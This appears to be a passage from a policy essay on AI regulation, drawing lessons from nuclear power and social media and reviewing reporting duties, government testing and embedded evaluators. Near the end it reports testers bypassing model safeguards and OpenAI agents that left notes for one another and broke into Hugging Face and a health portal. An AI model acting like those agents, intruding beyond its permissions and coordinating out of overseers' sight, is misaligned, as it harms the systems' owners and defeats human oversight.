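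Removing a rule late may also fail to undo its effects. When American companies started building reactors again in the 2010s, concrete work at two sites went eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed. One project, in South Carolina, ended in 2017 after its owners had spent $9 billion. The estimated cost of the other, in Georgia, had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. The firms had lost skills that a shorter licence review could not restore. It will take years of construction and operation to find out whether the newest changes make reactors cheaper or less safe.

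### What carries over to AI

Governments that want to lead in AI face the AEC's conflict of interest. The US Commerce Department and the British technology ministry both house bodies that test frontier models, and both are also responsible for helping their national industries grow. The AEC's experience suggests that this arrangement can hurt the industry as well as the public, because once people stopped trusting the agency's reassurances, they demanded a stricter regulator. But a separate safety regulator has a bias toward caution, since the public blames it for a meltdown but not for a reactor that nobody built. The 2024 law was an attempt to correct this bias. An AI regulator could be independent of the ministry that promotes the industry and still have a legal duty to publish what its restrictions cost.

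On scale, the comparison with nuclear power is less discouraging for AI. Data centres are large and expensive, and developers are ordering them on demand forecasts that may prove as inflated as those of the 1970s. But the same chips can run a different model next month, whereas a light-water reactor cannot be converted into a gas-cooled one. A developer also learns what a new model can do within months, rather than after a decade. AI resembles nuclear power more closely when companies make training runs several times larger before anyone understands the previous model, as utilities did when they ordered 926-megawatt reactors on the basis of 200-megawatt ones. A government worried about this could limit the size of each increase without choosing between designs.

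Rules written after an accident are likely to cost less in AI than they did in nuclear power, at least for hosted models, which developers can change without rebuilding anything. Published models are more like the reactors already finished in 1979, except that regulators could order a reactor to close but cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The American response to the 1979 accident was expensive mainly because companies could not tell which new requirements would apply to plants they had already started building. Lawmakers can prevent the same uncertainty in AI by specifying, before any accident, which existing models a new safeguard will cover and how long developers will have to comply.

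## The internet and the regret over social media

American reactor builders spent the 1970s trying to keep up with new rules. Internet companies faced few new rules two decades later, because Congress and the Clinton administration decided to limit regulation and wrote part of that decision into law. In 2023 several senators called the result a failure and cited it as a reason to regulate AI early.

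### What Congress decided in 1996

A newspaper is responsible for libel it prints, while a bookshop is usually responsible for libel in the books it sells only if it knew about it. The first online services did not clearly fit either category. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe like a bookshop because it did not review what people posted. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy like a newspaper because it removed some offensive posts. A service that tried to keep its message boards clean therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored them.

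Congress dealt with this problem in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts, and a service that removes material in good faith keeps its protection. The exceptions include federal crimes and copyright. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the section very broadly, ruling that it protected America Online from a lawsuit by a man who had repeatedly complained about hoax advertisements carrying his telephone number.

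Libel and negligence law already applied to online services in these years, although people sometimes say the law had not yet caught up with the internet. Congress exempted the services from part of it. The same Act also imposed a strict new ban on sending indecent material to children online, which the Supreme Court struck down in June 1997 because it would have restricted too much speech between adults. Section 230 survived and was still in force when the senators met 26 years later.

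### The 1997 framework

In December 1992 Al Gore, then vice president-elect, wanted the federal government to build high-capacity networks and hand them over to industry later. By July 1997 the Clinton White House credited private companies with the internet's growth. Simon, writing in the *Wilson Quarterly*, called this change "an extraordinary turnabout".

The Clinton White House set out its new policy in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, asking governments to let the private sector lead and to avoid unnecessary rules and taxes. Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). At the launch, according to RFE/RL (1997), he also promised to seek a worldwide ban on discriminatory taxes and tariffs on the internet.

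One reason for restraint was that technology would change before governments finished writing their rules. Another was the fear that the rules would become entrenched. The White House wanted countries to agree on a tariff-free internet quickly, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs".

The policy had exceptions. The administration supported new copyright treaties and wanted encryption systems that would let the police recover keys. For electronic payments, it preferred to monitor experiments case by case and accepted that it might have to intervene later. On privacy, it trusted industry to regulate itself but warned that it would "reevaluate this policy" if that failed.

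The privacy warning was a kind of if-then commitment without a test or a deadline. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported that only 20% of the commercial websites in its random sample had at least partly adopted all four of its basic privacy practices. A majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a law, but Congress did not pass one, and the agency's next chairman dropped the request in 2001. Waiting was reasonable in 1997, when online commerce was young. The failure came in 2000, when the evidence was available but no one was required to act on it.

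### Domain names

The internet's early engineers also made choices with effects they did not foresee. The domain name system translates a name such as senate.gov into a computer's numerical address. Engineers introduced it in 1983 because one institute could no longer keep an up-to-date list of every machine on the network. Each name had to be unique, and whoever asked for it first got it.

This worked well for universities and laboratories. When companies moved onto the web, names became valuable, and the system clashed with trademark law, which lets an airline and a maker of taps both call themselves Delta. In 1994 the journalist Joshua Quittner registered mcdonalds.com to show that the restaurant chain had not done so. In 1997 the White House suggested settling such conflicts by contract. Since 1999 ICANN, the non-profit that had taken over the system, has required anyone registering a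 .com name to agree by contract to cheap arbitration if a trademark owner complains.

Another weakness has been much harder to correct. In the original design, a computer could not check that the answer it received was genuine, so an attacker could send people to a fake site. Engineers published a remedy in the 1990s, but most .com names still do not use it, because a vast number of website owners and network operators must each act separately. Although both problems came from the same early design, ICANN could fix the first one late because it controlled the contracts, while nobody could order everyone to fix the second.

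### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) listed "social media regrets" first among the hearing's themes.

The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), supports this. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the risks became real. Chris Coons said that the country must not be as late again. Dick Durbin recalled that the government had been inclined to get out of the way of a new industry and see what happened, and said, "I don't want to repeat that mistake again." He also said that Section 230 had relieved the industry of liability "for a period of time",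 but the law contains no end date.

The senators agreed much more about the mistake than about the remedy. Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. Josh Hawley expected companies to capture any such agency and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Blumenthal warned that AI companies would "run circles around" a regulator without enough money and scientists.

Put step by step, their argument runs as follows:

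1. Social media did serious harm.
2. Rules adopted early would have prevented much of it.
3. Because Congress waited, the harm became harder to control.
4. AI is like social media in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore Congress should adopt rules for AI early.

### How much harm social media did

Durbin's examples of harm were child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Nobody seriously disputes that these happen on social media, although some would have happened elsewhere. Researchers disagree much more about whether social media has damaged the mental health of adolescents in general.

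Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's first years. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so researchers could compare students who had just gained access with students who did not yet have it. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th.

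For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of adult Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. The group's well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept their accounts.

Orben and Przybylski reached a well-known, more sceptical result in 2019. Using survey data from more than 350,000 adolescents, they found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. This figure covers television and games as well as social media, and a correlation cannot show whether screens make adolescents unhappy or unhappy adolescents spend more time on screens.

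These results all describe a small average effect, so they are closer than the public argument makes them seem. A small average effect can still matter in a large population. Suppose 10% of 20 million adolescents have symptoms severe enough to need treatment, and social media worsens everyone's mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the share needing treatment rises to about 11.6%, or roughly 300,000 more people. The number could be quite different if the effect falls mainly on a vulnerable minority.

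None of the three studies measured the effect of TikTok on a 12-year-old with a phone, which is what now worries parents most. The college students were mostly adults using a website that had no "like" button. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks the harm is large, argues that experiments on individuals miss part of it, because a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. That criticism is fair for the 2018 experiment but applies less to the college study, in which whole campuses gained access together and the estimated effect was just as small.

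Official bodies reached different but compatible conclusions, partly because they placed the burden of proof differently. A week after the hearing, the US Surgeon General warned that there was not enough evidence that social media was sufficiently safe for children. The National Academies later concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. The first premise is therefore well supported for crimes such as child exploitation, but uncertain for the claim about a whole generation.

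### Whether early rules would have prevented it

In the mid-2000s, legislators worried about social media mainly because of predators. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries block social networking sites, but the Senate never passed it. Facebook introduced its news feed that September and the "like" button in 2009, and Instagram opened in 2010. About a quarter of American teenagers had a smartphone in 2011, and 95% had access to one by 2018. A law written in 2004 or even 2010 would probably have missed the features that people now blame, much as Parliament missed leaded petrol in 1908.

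Congress did adopt one early rule, six years before Facebook launched. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Most large platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking users for their date of birth, but many families got around the rule. In 2011, danah boyd and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American parents and found that 55% of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account. About three-quarters of these parents had helped to create it.

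Europe offers an imperfect test of whether Section 230 was the main mistake. Under a European directive from 2000, a platform can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal material and fails to remove it promptly. That is stricter than the American rule, yet European governments have similar complaints about the same platforms. The test is imperfect because American companies designed most of these products under American law. But much of what people object to is the way platforms present legal material to hold attention, such as endless scrolling, and a rule about illegal posts does not cover that.

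A general privacy law is a better candidate for an early rule that would have helped. The Federal Trade Commission asked for such a law four years before Facebook existed, based on evidence it already had. The law might have limited the tracking that makes targeted advertising profitable, and so weakened companies' incentive to keep people online as long as possible, though nobody can say by how much. Lawmakers would not have needed to predict effects on body image or bullying, because the law would have addressed something companies were already doing.

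Some of the evidence also reached the public later than it had to. In 2019 and 2020, while outsiders argued over surveys, Facebook was studying its own users. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed this internal research in 2021. In it, many teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies.

### Choosing the precedent afterwards

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by asking people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know. A senator looking back in 2023 at Facebook in 2004 also knew the outcome and was prone to the same error.

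The choice of social media as the precedent is a separate problem, because the senators picked a technology that government had left alone and that people came to regret. If governments had left twenty technologies alone and regretted two, an accurate account of either of those two would still give a misleading impression of the usual result. Online shopping grew under the same 1997 policy, and hardly anyone wishes that Congress had required online shops to get a licence.

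Many people also worried about technologies that later seemed harmless. In 1941 the physician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio crime dramas and horror films, but few people now regret that Congress did not restrict either.

Early rules can cause regret too. The Clinton administration's plan for recoverable encryption keys would have created a second way into private messages, and security experts warned that criminals could use it. The government never made the plan compulsory, but a 1994 law did require phone companies to build wiretapping systems, and Chinese hackers got into some of them in 2024.

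An estimate of how often waiting to regulate goes wrong has to include the technologies that never led to a hearing, as well as those that did. Even a complete count would not settle whether to wait, because one large loss can outweigh many small gains.

### Control after twenty years

At the hearing, Marcus said that with social media "many unfortunate decisions got locked in". Governments have since tried to change some of those decisions, and the results differ a good deal from place to place.

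The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. They must assess the risks their services pose, including risks to children, and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against a new TikTok feature that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the feature within days and, 105 days after the case opened, promised never to bring it back in the EU. A broader case on TikTok's basic design, opened in February 2024, took two years to reach even a preliminary finding that features such as infinite scroll broke the law. The difference is consistent with entrenchment, because a company gives up a feature it has just launched far more readily than one its whole business relies on.

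Australia went further and required platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, about a week after ministers introduced it, so the industry's size did not stop a determined government from legislating. The ban took effect in December 2025. The first official figures, in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), cover the next three months:

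| Share of Australian under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The number of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only about a twentieth. Some of the fall may reflect the school calendar, since Australia's summer holidays begin in December. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents, which also found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents used a fake account, and up to 29% borrowed someone else's. Daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds, the youngest group.

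*Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (The News International, 2026) reports that Australia's online safety regulator blames the platforms for weak age checks and is investigating five of them. The government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. It has compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, according to *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026). The comparison is reasonable, because a law that many teenagers break can still reduce harm. Children do not seem to have moved to chatbots instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI.

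Delay alone may not explain the ban's weak start, even though most Australian children were already using social media when the ban began. American children evaded the age limit of 13 when Facebook was only a few years old, and the usual check then was a date of birth that anyone could make up. Platforms can now estimate age from a photograph, so enforcement may have become technically easier while children grew more attached to the platforms.

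In the United States, change has come mainly through the courts. Congress significantly narrowed Section 230 only once before the 2023 hearing, with a 2018 law on sex trafficking. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal promoted at the hearing, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but did not get a vote in the House that year. Lawyers found a way around Section 230 by suing over how companies designed their products instead of what users had posted.

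On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman who used their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The verdict concerns one person and how two companies behaved, so it does little to settle the dispute about average effects.

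A larger case followed in August, when a group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in California. The Associated Press' *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* (2026) called it possibly the most consequential of thousands of lawsuits over child safety. In opening statements, the states' lawyer said Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to mental health, while Meta called its safety practices best in class (Law360, *'Profits Won'*). On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) says the agreement settled claims by 47 states, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* counts 29 in the deal the judge approved.

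The $17 billion settlement is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the company can afford it, but it is far too large to ignore. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) says the court expected Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to testify, but the settlement ended the trial before he did. Lawsuits can make public what a company knows, but a defendant with enough money can often prevent that by settling.

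The third premise is therefore partly right. Late control was slow and incomplete, and it didn't help people who had already been harmed growing up. But Meta and TikTok run their own services and can change them for everyone at once, as an AI company can with a hosted model. In the United States, the law shielding these products from legal liability has been harder to change than the products themselves.

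### Whether AI is alike

Altman told the senators that AI "is not social media" and needed a different response. He described ChatGPT as a tool that one person used alone, with output that reached others only if that person shared it. He added that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and was so short of chips that it would rather people used its products less.

The second difference did not last. When Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman replied that he "wouldn't say never", and the company began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026. An AI company that sells advertising has much the same reason as Meta to keep people using its product. Hawley had raised this danger at the hearing, when he imagined AI systems that could predict exactly what will hold each person's attention.

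A legal difference has mattered more. Section 230 protects a service from liability for what other people post, but a chatbot writes its own replies. Marcus pointed this out, and Altman said OpenAI was not claiming the protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have also said it does not cover generative AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. If the great mistake of 1996 was to block lawsuits against internet services, Congress could avoid repeating it in 2023 without passing a law.

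Altman also defended releasing AI systems while they are still weak, arguing that this gives people and institutions time to understand them and work out what rules they need. Social media is an awkward precedent for that view, because companies released it gradually and billions of people gained experience with it, but Congress did little with the lessons.

Companion chatbots closely resemble social media, since they affect people through long use and the companies hold most of the data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon has little in common with Instagram, because one user could cause the harm in a single day. To support his proposal for licences, Graham needs a comparison with a technology that can cause harm that suddenly, such as the nuclear plants he mentioned at the hearing.

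## Reporting duties and government access before restrictions

The licence Graham wanted would let officials keep a model off the market. To use that power well, they would have to know which models were dangerous, and in 2023 they did not. A government that lacks this knowledge can begin with a visibility measure, which gives it information about models without restricting them. For example, the government could require companies to report what they are training, or send its own staff to test a model before release.

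A company with a reporting duty can carry on once it files its report, without waiting for an answer as it would for a licence. The duty is still firmer than the voluntary promises that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023, because companies can't drop it when they have bad news to report, and it also binds competitors who never promised anything.

How much a reporting duty helps with the knowledge side of Collingridge's dilemma depends on whether companies already know what regulators don't. In 2019 and 2020, Facebook had research on how teenage girls felt about Instagram that legislators lacked, and a reporting duty could easily have given it to them. In 1908, Parliament could have made every carmaker report everything it knew and still have learned nothing about leaded petrol, which nobody had invented yet. A reporting duty helps in a case like that only if it also leads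 somebody to run tests that nobody would otherwise have run.

### A proposal from 2021

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, wanted governments to do much of this testing themselves. Clark worked at Anthropic and Whittlestone at the University of Cambridge. They cited Collingridge for the claim that technology moves too fast for traditional governance, which is really the pacing problem, but their remedy addressed governments' lack of information. The techniques then affecting society had been in development for well over a decade, and researchers routinely published test scores, datasets and details of the compute they used, but governments were not collecting this information systematically.

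Whittlestone and Clark's best example was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic differences. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests continuously to detect changes, and to track research in the same way. If AI for attacking software was improving faster than AI for defending it, a government could fund defence without restricting anyone.

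In a footnote, the 2021 proposal ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, so governments would see only what an ordinary customer could. That limit was reasonable at the time but soon excluded a great deal of information. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 without saying how much compute it had used, and the most active model in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a model OpenAI never intended to release.

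### The federal duty of 2023

Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies training or planning a model above 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected it, who held the model's weights, and what safety tests had found. Until NIST wrote its own guidance, the test results had to cover the model's ability to help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, and copy itself. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

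Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At its theoretical full speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. Officials could therefore learn from the reports who would soon be able to train a model that crossed the threshold.

Congress had passed no law for this, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The Mercatus Center points out that the reach of these powers depends on the definition of "national defense". The Commerce Department argued that arms makers would build the models into aircraft, satellites and security software, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and safe from attack. This is a plausible reason to ask for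 the information, but an indirect one, because the duty was also meant to reveal dangers to the public.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. Its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have made the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it planned a training run above the threshold in the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order, and the reporting duty lapsed because no statute specifically required it.

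### Testing by the British and American institutes

Companies can report only what they have found, so Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models themselves. At Bletchley in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should help test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the American institute test their major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, and then OpenAI's o1.

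The American testers got round Claude's built-in safeguards in most attempts. In 2025 they also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws could have taken over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Developers have good reason to welcome this free help, but less so when a finding would delay a release. Neither institute could require a company to provide a model for testing or delay its release.

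### California, New York and the European Union

California passed the first American statute on the subject. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and a year later signed a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must:

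- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days (smaller frontier developers must do this too).

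The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe what they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can also penalise a company for breaking its own framework, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, so a once-voluntary promise becomes enforceable.

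New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act's thresholds and most of its duties now match those in California's law. The main differences are a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers that are privately held must also tell the office who owns 5% or more of the company. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the final version cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts. Illinois has since adopted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

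The EU's AI Act imposes more duties. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice gives the details for companies that sign it. Winter and Bullock (2026) explain in *Radical Optionality* that a company writes a safety framework and then a separate report showing how each model complies with it. Much of this material goes to the European AI Office instead of the public, so it can contain more detail than the documents American states require. The Act is more than a visibility measure because it also requires developers to act on the risks they find.

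| Duty | Who receives the information | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023–2025 | Commerce Department | None (quarterly reports proposed) | $10,000 or a year in prison |
| California, from January 2026 | Emergency office and the public | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Financial services department and the public | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
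| EU, from August 2025 | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

A $1 million fine is less than 18 hours of revenue for a company just large enough to face California's full duties, so the fine alone is a weak reason to comply. A company may care more about a public lawsuit from the attorney general.

### Evaluators inside the companies

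In autumn 2026 two developers let outsiders observe their work from inside the company. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

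OpenAI (November 2026) followed with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People inside a company can notice things that no one thought to put in a report. Someone with access to OpenAI's logs in May 2026 might have seen the notes its agents were leaving for one another, weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But METR has less authority than a bank examiner, because it is at Anthropic by invitation. A bank examiner works for the government, and a bank that dislikes the examiner's findings can't end the visit.

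### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who both work at the Institute for Law & AI, fit measures like these into a general strategy. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while building the ability to regulate it competently later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI might change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
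3. A technology with that much military importance will inevitably come under some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for this, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

The argument against permissionless innovation depends mostly on the third assumption. If regulation is coming anyway, even its opponents should prefer an informed regulator. Winter and Bullock defend the assumption by pointing out that hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. This will not persuade a reader who expects AI to resemble ordinary software, but that reader has probably already rejected the first assumption.

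Their list of measures starts with reporting and transparency duties, followed by independent audits. They also want stronger whistleblower protection, channels for sharing information among agencies and allied governments, government testing, better security for model weights, and definitions that an agency can update. They ask Congress not to override state laws until it has decided what should replace them. Above all, they want governments to hire more experts.

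The proposal is "radical" in its budget. They would have governments spend almost without limit on such measures, because they think even a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify the money. This reasoning is too broad, since it would support nearly any project with a small chance of helping. Money also may not be the main constraint. They report that Britain's institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but private companies can pay salaries that no government will match.

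They say that all this would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their example is the proposed federal rule, under which they say about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. The bureau's own estimate, in the Federal Register, is 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. Divided among five companies, that is 1,000 hours each, or about half of one employee's working year. After each email, the bureau would also have asked questions.

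Even so, the claim holds up for this rule. At $200 an hour, 5,000 hours of work cost $1 million, while a single training run at the threshold costs roughly $100 million. A leak would do much more harm, because the reports would have described how each company protected its weights, and those details would help a thief. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive". Audits are more intrusive, as Winter and Bullock concede. Several light duties may also add up, since one incident could soon require separate reports to California, New York and the EU, each with its own deadline.

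### An attack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was an early test of California's law. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. That part requires no injury, but an agent can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone.

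This is a serious flaw in a law intended to provide evidence. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses to learn about faults before they kill someone, but most of California's definition applies only after harm has occurred. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted without a user's request. This description fits what OpenAI's agents did much better. Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

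New York's faster deadline would not have helped, because the state adopted nearly the same definition. The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Information Age reported a similar delay in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a health data portal in June and the government did not hear of it until September ("Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", November 2026).

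In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Who decides what to measure

SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Developers must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. The quarterly summary covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that did no assessment would have nothing to summarise. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones.

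Published frameworks give outsiders specific promises to check, and SB 53 adds a legal penalty for breaking them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the California law, defends letting companies design their own practices because they have much of the technical expertise. Governments would then check the results, though the report says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, served on the report's advisory group, which suggests that this approach can attract people who disagree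 about stricter rules.

Employees could correct a misleading report if they felt safe doing so. SB 53 protects those who disclose a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, but Winter and Bullock note that this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing such risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. An engineer on another team who found the agents' notes might not have qualified.

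### What the public has learned

The duties have so far revealed little to the public beyond frameworks and model reports, which some companies were already publishing. The answers to the 2024 federal survey are confidential by law. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records act. Its emergency office must publish annual summaries of incidents starting in January 2027, and New York's equivalent begins a year later. Both states' summaries will be anonymized and aggregated. There are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful may also reveal which company it describes.

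Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a full account of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Winter and Bullock suggest a sensible division, in which the public gets what companies can disclose without competitive harm and a secure government office gets the rest. But voters then can't tell whether the office did anything with what it received. The office could at least publish how many reports arrived and how many led to action, without revealing anything about any model.

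### Information without the power to use it

If the office in California learns that a company is using a dangerous model internally, it can pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop the model. In the earlier worked example, a reporting duty was slightly worse than waiting when nobody acted on the reports. Something similar happened with internet privacy in 2000, when the Federal Trade Commission had its evidence but Congress did not pass a law.

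A reporting law can make inaction easier, because legislators can cite it as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Newsom's choice of SB 53 over SB 1047 is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove that he would have signed a stricter bill if no lighter one had been available. But the information from reports shortens the delay before a later rule, because officials who already receive them know whom to call and what to ask, and have a record to compare the new problem with.

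Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that a government might learn of a danger and decide to act, but no longer be able to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the leading open models fit into about a terabyte, so nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, by an estimated 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take less than 4 × 10^24 in three years, and its developer would then not have to report to California.

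Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and the argument matters most to people who think a halt might become necessary. But it also exposes a gap in *Radical Optionality* by the essay's own standard. Winter and Bullock want to keep as many options open as possible, and they would protect model weights from theft, but their list includes nothing to help governments track the chips. Without that tracking, several of the stricter options would disappear.

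### Reporting as a first step towards control

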